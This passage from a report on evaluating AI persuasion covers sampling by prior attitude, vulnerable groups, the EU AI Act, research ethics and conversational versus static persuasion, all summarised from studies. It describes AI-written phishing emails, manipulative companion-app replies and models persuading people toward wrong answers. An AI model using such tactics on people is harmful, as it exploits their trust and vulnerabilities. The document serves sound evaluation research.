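Crossing the midpoint is still worth reporting when people have to choose a side, as in a referendum. But evaluators should also publish the average change for each range of prior attitudes and the share of people who moved away from the AI's position.

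### Balancing supporters, opponents and the undecided

An evaluator who wants to know how supporters, opponents and undecided people each respond should recruit roughly equal numbers of them. With 1,200 participants, that means 400 per group, with 200 in each condition. If adjusting for prior attitude reduces the unexplained standard deviation to 15 points, the margin of error for each group's effect is about 3 points. If the evaluator instead recruited without regard to prior attitude and only 10% of participants were undecided, each condition would have 60 undecided people, and the margin of error for their effect would be more than 5 points.

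Researchers can recruit equal groups by asking people to rate their view on the issue in a short survey, then inviting the same number from each group. They should ask for the rating again just before the conversation, since some people will have changed their answer. These groups are rarely equal in the public, so researchers should weight the average by each group's share of the population before using it as a forecast.

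The undecided group needs some care. In the peer review file, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu point out that a rating of 50 on a scale from Harris to Trump could mean liking both candidates equally, disliking them equally or not caring. An AI might easily persuade someone who has never thought about the choice but fail to persuade someone who has thought about it for months. Asking participants how certain they are would help to tell these people apart.

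A simpler way to balance supporters and opponents is to randomise which side the AI takes, as Lin and colleagues did. Suppose 70% of participants support a policy and 30% oppose it. Then 30% of the AI's audience disagrees with it when it argues for the policy, and 70% when it argues against. Across both versions, half of all participants hear an argument against their own view, whatever the original split.

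Randomising which side the model argues is less useful when only one side is dangerous. If an evaluation tests whether a model can talk parents out of vaccinating their children, showing that it can also talk them into it adds little. The evaluator should recruit enough parents who support vaccination for this test, because they are the ones the model could turn against it.

### Choosing the issues

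The choice of issues affects which attitudes participants start with. For the first conversations in the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues selected ten positions with moderate public support in YouGov polls, to avoid starting too close to either end of the scale. They also balanced left-wing and right-wing positions so that a participant's politics would not put them on the same side every time.

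People can hold strong views on an issue even when average support in a poll is moderate. Support averages 50 out of 100 if everyone is at 50, but also if half the public is at 10 and half is at 90. The AI would be talking to mostly undecided people in the first case and committed ones in the second. Evaluators therefore need to see the full distribution of prior attitudes before they choose an issue.

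Letting participants or persuaders choose the issues or positions can also skew the results. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, some participants named the policy issue that mattered most to them, and a referee worried that people hold especially fixed opinions on such issues. In the 2026 project, the debaters voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other persuaders, including the AI, had to use the same ones. This gave the human experts a fair chance, but the absolute effects may be larger than they would be on issues that weren't chosen for being easy to argue persuasively.

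The AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across those ten issues, so a study of only one or two could have produced a very different estimate. An evaluation should include several long-running disputes and several new questions, and report the results for each type separately. If existing beliefs offer protection, people should change their views less on the long-running disputes than on the new questions, even when their initial ratings are the same.

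## Are insecure or vulnerable people easier to persuade?

"Vulnerable" can mean materially insecure (over income and work), socially insecure (weak ties to other people) or psychologically insecure (low self-esteem or anxiety). Each kind of insecurity might make a person easier to persuade, whatever they believe about the issue. People with one kind often don't have the others. A retired banker, for example, may have plenty of money but nobody to talk to. An evaluator who wants to test vulnerable people therefore has to decide which kind of insecurity they mean.

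### Money and work

Ellul thought very poor people were too busy surviving to take much interest in general political questions. A more recent theory is that worrying about money takes up attention. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues gave reasoning tests to Indian sugarcane farmers, who receive most of their income at harvest. The same farmers scored lower before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it.

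In McGuire's terms, someone distracted by money worries might take in less of an argument, which would make them harder to persuade, but also notice fewer of its faults, which would make them easier to persuade. The farmers' scores can't show which effect is larger, because nobody tried to persuade the farmers.

Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2022) studied German towns whose firms depended on Danatbank, which failed in the 1931 banking crisis. Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on the bank's Jewish chairman. Support for the Nazis rose more in these towns than in others, especially where antisemitism had a long history. Hardship may have made people more receptive to an explanation that fitted their prejudices. But the researchers compared towns, not individuals, and people who lose their income may turn against a government even without propaganda.

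Direct evidence on whether financial strain affects AI persuasion is scarce. Lin and colleagues tested income as a possible moderator, but it wasn't the most important trait in either Canada or Poland. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Koreans chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after reading an AI's recommendation. Those who made changes typically carried out about half of what the AI recommended. All 400 participants had a job and a workplace pension, so the experiment can't show how someone without savings would respond.

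Actions that involve money are especially hard to compare across income groups. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, British participants could give up part of a £3 bonus for a cause. Someone who needs the £3 for a bus fare might keep it even if the AI had convinced them. A control group of equally poor people doesn't solve this. If nobody in either group can afford to give, the measured effect will be close to zero however persuasive the model is. Signing a petition would be a fairer test because it costs nothing.

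### Social ties in the German army

The best-known evidence that social ties protect people from propaganda comes from the Second World War. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) asked why German soldiers kept fighting when they were clearly losing. Both men had worked in Allied psychological warfare. They drew on interrogations and opinion polls of German prisoners, captured documents, and reports from observers at the front.

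"Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II" attributes German soldiers' resistance to Allied propaganda to the primary group, the small set of comrades a soldier lived and fought with. As long as the group gave him companionship, respect and protection, he usually ignored appeals to turn against the Nazis. Appeals to save his own life worked better, mainly once his group had begun to break up. Deserters were often men who had never fitted into their units.

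According to Shils and Janowitz, Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent". This is the most disputed part of their argument. The historian Stephen Fritz mentions an earlier study, also based on interrogations of prisoners, that credited a mixture of comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler (reproduced in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016).

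Fritz also argues that comradeship and ideology supported each other. The Nazis presented their ideal "people's community" as a continuation of the solidarity of the First World War trenches, and the army used the idea to build cohesion. A close-knit unit could therefore protect a soldier from Allied propaganda while reinforcing the regime's own. Omer Bartov's *Hitler's Army* (1991) raises the different objection that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed many primary groups within weeks, yet the soldiers fought on.

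The evidence in the 1948 article has other weaknesses as an answer to the question of who is easiest to persuade:

- Nobody assigned soldiers to close or broken units at random. Units that fell apart had often suffered heavier losses, and exhausted men have many reasons to surrender.
- Prisoners are not typical soldiers, because they exclude everyone who escaped capture or died fighting.
- Surrender is an action. A soldier might have believed every word of a leaflet and stayed because he feared that his own side would shoot him or didn't want to abandon his friends.

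Close ties might stop people from acting on a new opinion without stopping them from forming it, so evaluators of AI persuasion need to measure both opinions and actions.

### Are isolated people easier to persuade?

Hannah Arendt made a related argument about whole societies in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She thought totalitarian movements drew strength from "atomised" people, who had lost the class, party and community ties that once gave them a place in the world. In a chapter added to a later edition, she described loneliness as the common ground of totalitarian terror. In her view, a lonely person has nobody to check their picture of reality with, and an ideology that explains everything from a single premise can take the place of shared experience.

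Arendt's evidence was historical, and the best test of her claim that isolation drove people to the Nazis goes against it. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) counted clubs and associations, such as choirs and sports clubs, in 229 German towns and cities between the wars, and found that the Nazi party grew faster in places with more of them. The pattern disappeared in German states with more stable governments, which suggests that clubs spread whatever political ideas their members brought in.

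The study measured towns rather than individuals, so the loneliest person in each town may still have been the easiest to recruit. But its findings make it hard to treat social ties as a general protection against propaganda. A participant whose ten friends all reject a conspiracy theory is in a very different position from one whose ten friends believe it. Evaluators should therefore ask what a participant's friends think about the issue, as well as how many friends the participant has.

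Research on fraud gives Arendt more support. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013) studied more than 4,000 older Americans. Among those with the most symptoms of depression and the least satisfying social lives, 14% reported having been defrauded in the previous five years, compared with about 4% of the rest. Lonely people may be easier to deceive, but they may also spend more time talking to strangers who call, or fraudsters may seek them out. An experiment in which everybody receives the same message could separate these explanations.

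### Anxiety and self-esteem

Low self-esteem doesn't reliably make people easier to persuade. In Rhodes and Wood's meta-analysis, people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to persuade. Anxiety may have a different effect. One theory holds that anxious people stop relying on habit and look for new information.

Ted Brader (2005) tested this theory with 286 adults in Massachusetts during an election campaign for governor. He showed them campaign advertisements with the same script but different music and images. The versions designed to frighten viewers made them rely less on their loyalties and more on what they had just seen. The experiment measured the effect of brief anxiety caused by an advertisement. Someone who is anxious all the time may respond differently, perhaps by avoiding the subject altogether.

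Frightening people may also backfire in a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it had appealed to fear or guilt. This was a correlation, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have turned to fear because a participant was already resisting, in which case the fear would not have caused the persuasion to fail.

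### Loneliness, mental health and attachment to chatbots

Some people now use chatbots for company, which extends the argument about social ties. If a lonely person confides mainly in an AI, the AI could be both the source of a persuasive message and the only "friend" they discuss it with.

Surveys of existing users can't show whether this makes people easier to influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that isolated people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot in the first place.

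Random assignment avoids this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to use a companion chatbot and others to a control task, and scored everyone's vulnerability on five measures: current mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). Over three weeks, vulnerable chatbot users didn't report a greater effect on their social lives than other users.

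This is mildly reassuring, but participants judged the chatbot's effects on their own social lives, and the chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. Combining five traits into one score can also hide opposite effects. If loneliness made people more open to a chatbot and low self-esteem made them warier of it, the combined score might show no difference. A persuasion experiment should report results for each trait separately.

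Heavy chatbot use is another possible moderator. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), frequent AI users trusted the AI more than other participants did, but trust didn't explain how the warmth and personalisation of the AI's answers affected participants' confidence in experts. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, by contrast, people with more trust in AI were easier to persuade. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of dependence, since a programmer may use a chatbot all day to write code but give no weight to its answers about immigration.

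These questions matter beyond politics because people take personal advice from chatbots. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. If 10% of such a sample were severely lonely, those people, about 230 in all, would be enough to detect a large difference in how readily they follow advice but not a small one.

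### Older people

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on age and mental ability. The researchers tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 at Kobe University in Japan. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. In the "switch" version, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the "footbridge" version, pushing a man off a bridge stops it.

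Participants then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and answered again. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dilemma | Younger adults who changed sides | Older adults who changed sides | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 16 points | about ±16 points |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 8 points | about ±17 points |

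Across both dilemmas, the age difference in changing sides was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older adults also moved significantly further on the six-point answer scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

Mental ability seemed to matter only among older adults judging the footbridge dilemma, where those who changed sides scored lower than those who didn't on nine of ten subtests of a standard intelligence test. Tamura and colleagues found no such pattern for the switch dilemma or among the students. They ran four overall comparisons, two for each age group, and only the footbridge comparison in older adults reached the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.05. If ability made no difference and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

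Other features of the study make it hard to attribute the result to age itself. Only 12% of the older adults had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT, compared with 84% of the students, so the chatbot may have impressed them more. Everyone also saw a counterargument. Without a group that simply answered twice, the researchers can't tell how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from people being unsure. This matters because, in both dilemmas, participants who found the decision difficult were more likely to change their answer.

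However, the study may understate the effect on frailer people. The older participants had an average IQ of 116, compared with a norm of 100 for their age, and none reported a history of dementia. They also came to the laboratory on two days, which many people in poor health would find difficult.

Other experiments don't support a general rule about age. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that older people were harder to persuade about a presidential election. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports no significant difference by age in an experiment with spoken conversations. One possible reason for the difference is that older people have had decades to settle their views on political parties but have probably spent little time thinking about trolley problems. Balancing a sample by age may therefore be useful, but age is a poor substitute for directly measuring mental ability, confidence and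 knowledge of the issue.

### The phishing test

Worries about older adults most often concern fraud. In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described a test that the news agency ran with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher. Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into revealing sensitive information. The team recruited 108 older volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. About 11% clicked on a link in an AI-written email.

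This test shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people. It doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive, because the test had no younger participants. It also didn't include human-written emails, so it can't show that AI made the messages more effective.

11% of 108 people is about 12, and the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way. The team also chose the emails that seemed most likely to work, which Reuters acknowledges may have raised the figure.

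For comparison, Reuters cites the cybersecurity firm Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. The 11% is a share of people, each of whom received several emails, while the 5.8% is a share of emails, so the two figures don't show that older people are twice as vulnerable as office workers. If each volunteer received three emails and 12 volunteers clicked once each, the rate per email would be 12/324, or 3.7%, which is lower than the rate for employees.

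The volunteers also knew they were in a study of emails, but not that the emails would be deceptive. This may have made some more alert and led others to assume that a message from a university study was safe to open.

### Why the law treats vulnerable people separately

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The act's introductory text gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require proof that vulnerable groups are easier to persuade on average.

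The list covers material insecurity fairly clearly. Whether it covers psychological insecurity is less clear, because a long-term mental illness can count as a disability but ordinary low self-esteem presumably doesn't. Whether loneliness counts as a "social situation" is also debatable.

EU consumer law is more explicit about whose reactions count. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally judges a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. But it considers the average member of a vulnerable group instead if the practice is likely to distort only that group's choices and the trader could foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable to the practice because of infirmity, age or credulity.

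Suppose a sales chatbot talks 2% of all customers into a loan they can't afford, but 15% of customers with a learning disability. A large representative sample would produce a figure close to 2%, which could look acceptable for the average consumer. An evaluator would need to test enough customers with a learning disability to measure the 15% rate and judge whether it is acceptable for that group.

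The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. It focuses mainly on influence over large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could therefore evaluate a model carefully under the code, using a broad public sample, and still learn little about the people whom Article 5(1)(b) protects.

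Another gap is that Akbulut and colleagues, for ethical reasons, deliberately measured outcomes far below the significant-harm threshold in Article 5(1)(b). They argue that small effects on individuals can add up to large harm across a society, but the article also covers significant harm to a single vulnerable person.

### How to test people who could come to harm

Akbulut and colleagues base their refusal to cause real harm on the *Belmont Report* (1979), an American statement of research ethics. Under the same report, researchers should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Excluding vulnerable people protects them from the experiment, but it can leave them using a product that nobody has tested on people like them.

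Researchers can sometimes learn about the risks without exposing anyone to them. *GrandGuard* (2026) identifies 50 types of risk from 25 documented cases of AI-related harm to older adults, 1,000 posts from an online forum about elder care and six earlier studies. The list helps evaluators decide what to test, but such records don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well.

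Getting informed consent may change the result if it means telling participants exactly how an AI will try to influence them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told everyone there was no deception. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, by contrast, researchers told participants that real non-profit organisations were involved, and stopped them from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't check. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

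Deception of this kind is harder to justify for people who have trouble judging what a researcher might be hiding. As a compromise, researchers can say beforehand that some information may be one-sided or false, and that they will explain everything at the end. They can then ask a few simple questions to check whether the person has understood. Somebody who is short of money may also feel unable to give up a fee. Researchers can reduce this pressure by paying in full even if the participant leaves early.

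In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers asked participants to imagine using a fictional companion app and showed them manipulative replies to a user who was saying goodbye. This design avoided manipulating people who were attached to a chatbot, but an imagined goodbye can't show how someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year would react.

A test on a harmless topic can leave out what makes a person vulnerable. Debt might make someone desperate enough to believe a false loan offer without affecting their views on trolley problems. Evaluators could instead choose a topic that matters to the group and try to persuade its members to do something that would help them. An AI could encourage people in debt to contact a free advice service, or lonely people to join a local club. If they responded much more strongly than others, that would be a warning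 that a harmful message might also affect them more. It wouldn't prove this, because people may be more suspicious of an offer that asks them for money.

In the phishing test, anyone who clicked a link went straight to a debriefing page explaining that it was part of the study. In their debriefing, the Kobe researchers told participants that the trolley problems had no correct answer and that the AI had arguments ready for both sides. This was thoughtful, since some participants might otherwise have believed that the AI had judged their morals to be poor.

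A debriefing can also fail because participants with memory problems may forget the explanation and keep the false belief. Researchers should give them the explanation in writing, ask them to rate the issue again after the debriefing and a week later, and contact them again if the belief remains.

Researchers should set stopping rules before the study that define when to end a conversation or halt the whole experiment. A participant who mentions suicide, for example, should reach a trained person immediately. The study could start with a few lower-risk people and move on to more vulnerable groups only if the first participants come to no harm, much as early drug trials raise the dose in steps.

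A small trial in which no one suffers serious harm is only limited evidence of safety. If none of n participants is seriously harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 participants. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 participants with no serious harm among them, and they would have to resemble the people the researchers want to protect.

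Leaving a vulnerable group out of an evaluation may barely change the average. Suppose a conversation with a model would move 5% of the public by 30 points and everyone else by 8. The true average is 9.1 points. An evaluation that excludes the vulnerable group would find an average of 8, which is only 1.1 points too low, but it would miss an effect almost four times as large as the one it measured. Giving vulnerable people extra weight in the final figure can't correct this if none of them took part.

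## How does a conversation with an AI differ from earlier media?

Most of what researchers know about who is easy to persuade comes from studies of people who read a leaflet, watched an advertisement or talked to a canvasser. A conversation with an AI differs from all of these, so the people who changed their minds most in those studies may not be the ones an AI persuades most.

| Medium | Who responds to whom | Amount of information | Fit to the person | Arguing back | Repeated contact |
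|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Readers can't get an immediate reply | As much as the reader will read | Fits a readership | Silent | Daily or weekly for subscribers |
| Broadcast | Viewers can't get an immediate reply | About 75 words in a 30-second advertisement | Fits a channel's audience | Silent, or to others in the room | Often many times |
| Targeted advertising | The advertiser sees clicks | A few sentences or a short video | Fits people who share certain traits | Silent, or in comments | Often many times |
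| Human canvassing | Both sides respond | As much as a person can say in a few minutes | Adapts as the canvasser learns more | Aloud, with an answer | Usually once |
| AI conversation | Both sides respond | About 1,900 words in the 2026 UK project | Adapts from the first reply | In writing, with an answer | Once in most experiments, daily for some users |

The two word counts are estimates. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, and the AI in the 2026 project wrote about 6.5 replies of 294 words each.

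### Does it help that the AI can reply?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a static 200-word argument written by an AI model and others talk with the same model. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further in conversation than with the static argument, a gain of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%.

These figures imply that each static message moved people by about 7 points. A text that takes less than a minute to read therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation lasting several minutes.

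Argyle and colleagues found much less benefit from conversation in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

- a generic message;
- a message fitted to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly;
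- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The persuasive versions mostly moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and arguing directly in conversation was no more persuasive than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

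The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. If a message moves people by 3 points and a conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive, the conversation should add only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage proportional to the British one.

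They also checked that the main arguments were similar in every version by having GPT-4o summarise each text in one sentence. In the UK project, the model could add new facts with each reply in a conversation. If those facts account for much of the persuasion, keeping the arguments constant removes much of the advantage of conversation. But a one-sentence summary doesn't show how many facts a text contains, so this explanation remains unproven.

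The topics probably contributed too, since Americans have heard arguments about immigration for years, while many of the roughly 700 British issues were less familiar. However, every American who held a view heard the opposing case, which would tend to make the American shift larger, because opponents in the UK project moved further than average.

An evaluator could separate the effect of replying from the effect of saying more by having some participants read the AI's half of somebody else's conversation. These readers would get the same amount of argument as the person who had the conversation, but none of it would be written in response to them.

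Findings about human conversation may not carry over to AI. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers used deep canvassing, which involves listening without judgement and asking people about their own experiences. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to use deep canvassing, the models were less persuasive than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. People may care less about being heard by a machine, or typed chat may be poorly suited to sharing personal stories.

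An AI responds to what participants write, so they partly determine what they are exposed to. Everyone who reads a leaflet sees the same words, but someone who types a detailed objection to an AI gets a different conversation from someone who types "ok". If graduates change their views more than other people do, they may be more open to persuasion, or their questions may have led the AI to give better arguments. Evaluators should therefore recruit people who write very little as well as fluent writers, and report how many words and factual claims each group received.

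### How much information can people take in?

The best evidence on the amount of information comes from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who limited an AI to roughly human speed and length. They compared it with 43 elite debaters who had already lost to the AI once. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their old conversations had changed the participant's view and what the AI would have said in their place.

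The restricted AI waited an average of 92 seconds before each reply. Its messages also had to match the debaters' average length, but models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day with this formula:

requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 54 words and the model averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, the researchers would request (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words for the second half.

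The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. With the restrictions, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the restrictions and 6.5 without them, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop in its lead.

Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower, on 100-point scales, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment of the conversation and for how well the AI understood them fell about half as much.

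This fits the researchers' explanation that the AI is more persuasive because it gives people more information. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of factual claims closely predicted the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the comparison between the coached debaters and the restricted AI doesn't fit well. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than these debaters, yet going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points.

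The debaters may have had some other strength that made up for their lack of facts. Speed itself could also matter, but the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

Reading speed matters much more in a conversation with an AI than in a short advertisement, because there is more text to read. Adults typically read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so the AI's 1,900 words take about eight minutes. Someone who reads half as fast would need 16 minutes just to read them, which is longer than the median conversation of 14 minutes.

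Slow readers wouldn't necessarily be harder to persuade, even if they took in fewer of the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, so a slow reader could be impressed by a long list of facts without checking any of them. Evaluators should time participants on a short passage beforehand and record whether they are using a phone.

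### Does fitting the message to the person help?

Advertisers have long tried to match messages to audiences, and language models make it easy to write a different message for each person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages from ChatGPT influenced readers more when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from fitting a message to someone's background and political views.

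*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested static messages and suggests that personalisation might help more in a conversation of several turns.

The 2025 UK project tested this idea in three ways. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. They trained others on conversations that included personal information, such as age and party. In the third method, a separate model used the information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

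Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a result that sounds much larger. In their experiment, 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the same project, describes the format. Each debate lasted ten minutes, and participants were randomly assigned a side to argue. In some debates, the researchers gave GPT-4 its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

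With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

But this comparison changes two things at once, the persuader (AI or human) and whether it has personal information. The effect of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with and without that information. The original paper described this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. It now gives a 48.7% increase in the odds from personalisation, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07).

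By the same conversion as before, the personalised version would be more persuasive about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. Because that range includes both no advantage and a large one, the debate results are consistent with the small British effect, which the UK researchers measured much more precisely.

The 0.43 points also don't include everything an AI gains by adapting. A model given no personal data still learns about participants from what they type and can respond to it. The experiment measured only the extra benefit of having personal data in advance.

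Personalisation makes people who are unusual for their group more relevant to an evaluation. A left-wing farmer might receive arguments meant for conservative farmers and find them irritating or even insulting. In a sample with few such people, these failures would barely affect the average result.

When people have confided in a chatbot for months, it may have far more information about them than their age and political party. None of these experiments gave a model that much information. Evaluators could recruit regular users and, with their permission, test whether a model is more persuasive when it has access to their saved conversations.

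### Do people argue back?

Audiences also argued with earlier media, but mostly in their heads. In 1964, Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played students a speech attacking fraternities, the social clubs at American universities. In some of their experiments, fraternity members changed their views more when the speech was played over an amusing, unrelated film, presumably because the film distracted them from thinking of objections. In a chat with an AI, people can type their objections, so researchers can count them.

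*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view.

People argued less and moved further towards their partner's position when they thought the partner was an AI. Tomaino's explanation is that people consider an AI's position fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

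In studies by Zakary Tormala and his colleagues, people were more open to opposing political positions when the message came from an AI (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers suggest this is because participants tended to think that an AI isn't trying to persuade them, has no built-in bias and knows a great deal. Someone who distrusts AI companies might react the opposite way.

Other evidence suggests that the AI label matters less. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study where 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with GPT-4o. Their belief fell whether or not they recognised their partner as an AI. A possible explanation is that people debate exercise routines mainly for enjoyment and lose interest when the partner is a machine, whereas specific evidence about a factual claim is relevant whoever provides it.

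In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who believed they were facing an AI agreed more with their opponent. But FBK Magazine notes that participants may have changed their minds first and then concluded that such a good opponent must be an AI. Randomly assigning the label, as Tomaino did, avoids this problem.

If Tomaino is right, the AI in the 2026 UK project might have been more persuasive had participants known it was an AI. Its long, immediate replies may have discouraged objections anyway, because people had so much to read before they could answer.

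Participants who enjoy arguing deserve attention, as do those with strong views about what an AI is. Before the conversation, evaluators can ask participants whether they think an AI can change its position and whether they expect it to be neutral. Asking everyone these questions could raise suspicion, so a separate survey a few days earlier would be safer.

### How long does the effect last, and does repetition weaken it?

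An advertiser can repeat a message to stop its effect from fading. In a 2011 study, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and how heavily a candidate for governor of Texas advertised on television in different areas. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect faded quickly.

The effects of AI conversations seem to last longer than that. In the 2025 UK project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up described earlier, 1.9 of the original 12.9 percentage points remained after five to ten months.

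If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, almost none of the original 12.9 points would remain after ten months. Together, then, the two results suggest that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and issues. The later follow-up was not part of the original research plan, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

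How long a change in opinion lasts may also depend on the type of belief, since the drop in conspiracy beliefs described earlier was still present after two months. To learn who keeps a new opinion, evaluators need a sample large enough to compare groups even after many participants drop out.

Repeated contact could renew the effect, but it also gives people more chances to learn that a source is unreliable. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this within a single session in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. On each question, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer.

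Overall, participants chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, reaching about 4 by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate did not change significantly.

Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Participants followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the rates were 59.1% and 60.0%.

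People who confidently resist a wrong answer probably already know more, so the drop doesn't prove that they had learned to distrust Claude. But there was no similar drop with human persuaders, which makes learned distrust a more plausible explanation.

A quiz lasting minutes can't show what happens when someone uses the same chatbot for a year. Political arguments also rarely have answers people can check, so users may not notice when a model is wrong. Kalla's eight-week experiment, described earlier, came closer to ordinary use but couldn't isolate the effect of repetition.

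Evaluators should also record participants' past experience with chatbots. A regular user who has caught several mistakes may be harder to persuade than a beginner, while one who has received good advice every day may be easier. Evaluators should ask participants whether an AI has misled them before, and test some of them over several weeks.

### Can studies of earlier media guide recruitment?

Older studies are a reasonable guide to which opinions a sample should include, because most AI results fit the parallel movement that Coppock found. Format may also matter less than it seems, since recent research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Evaluators can therefore still expect prior attitude and issue knowledge to be useful to measure.

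Older findings that a trait made no difference are much less useful. In 2020, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments that tested American presidential advertisements on 34,000 people. The advertisements had small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

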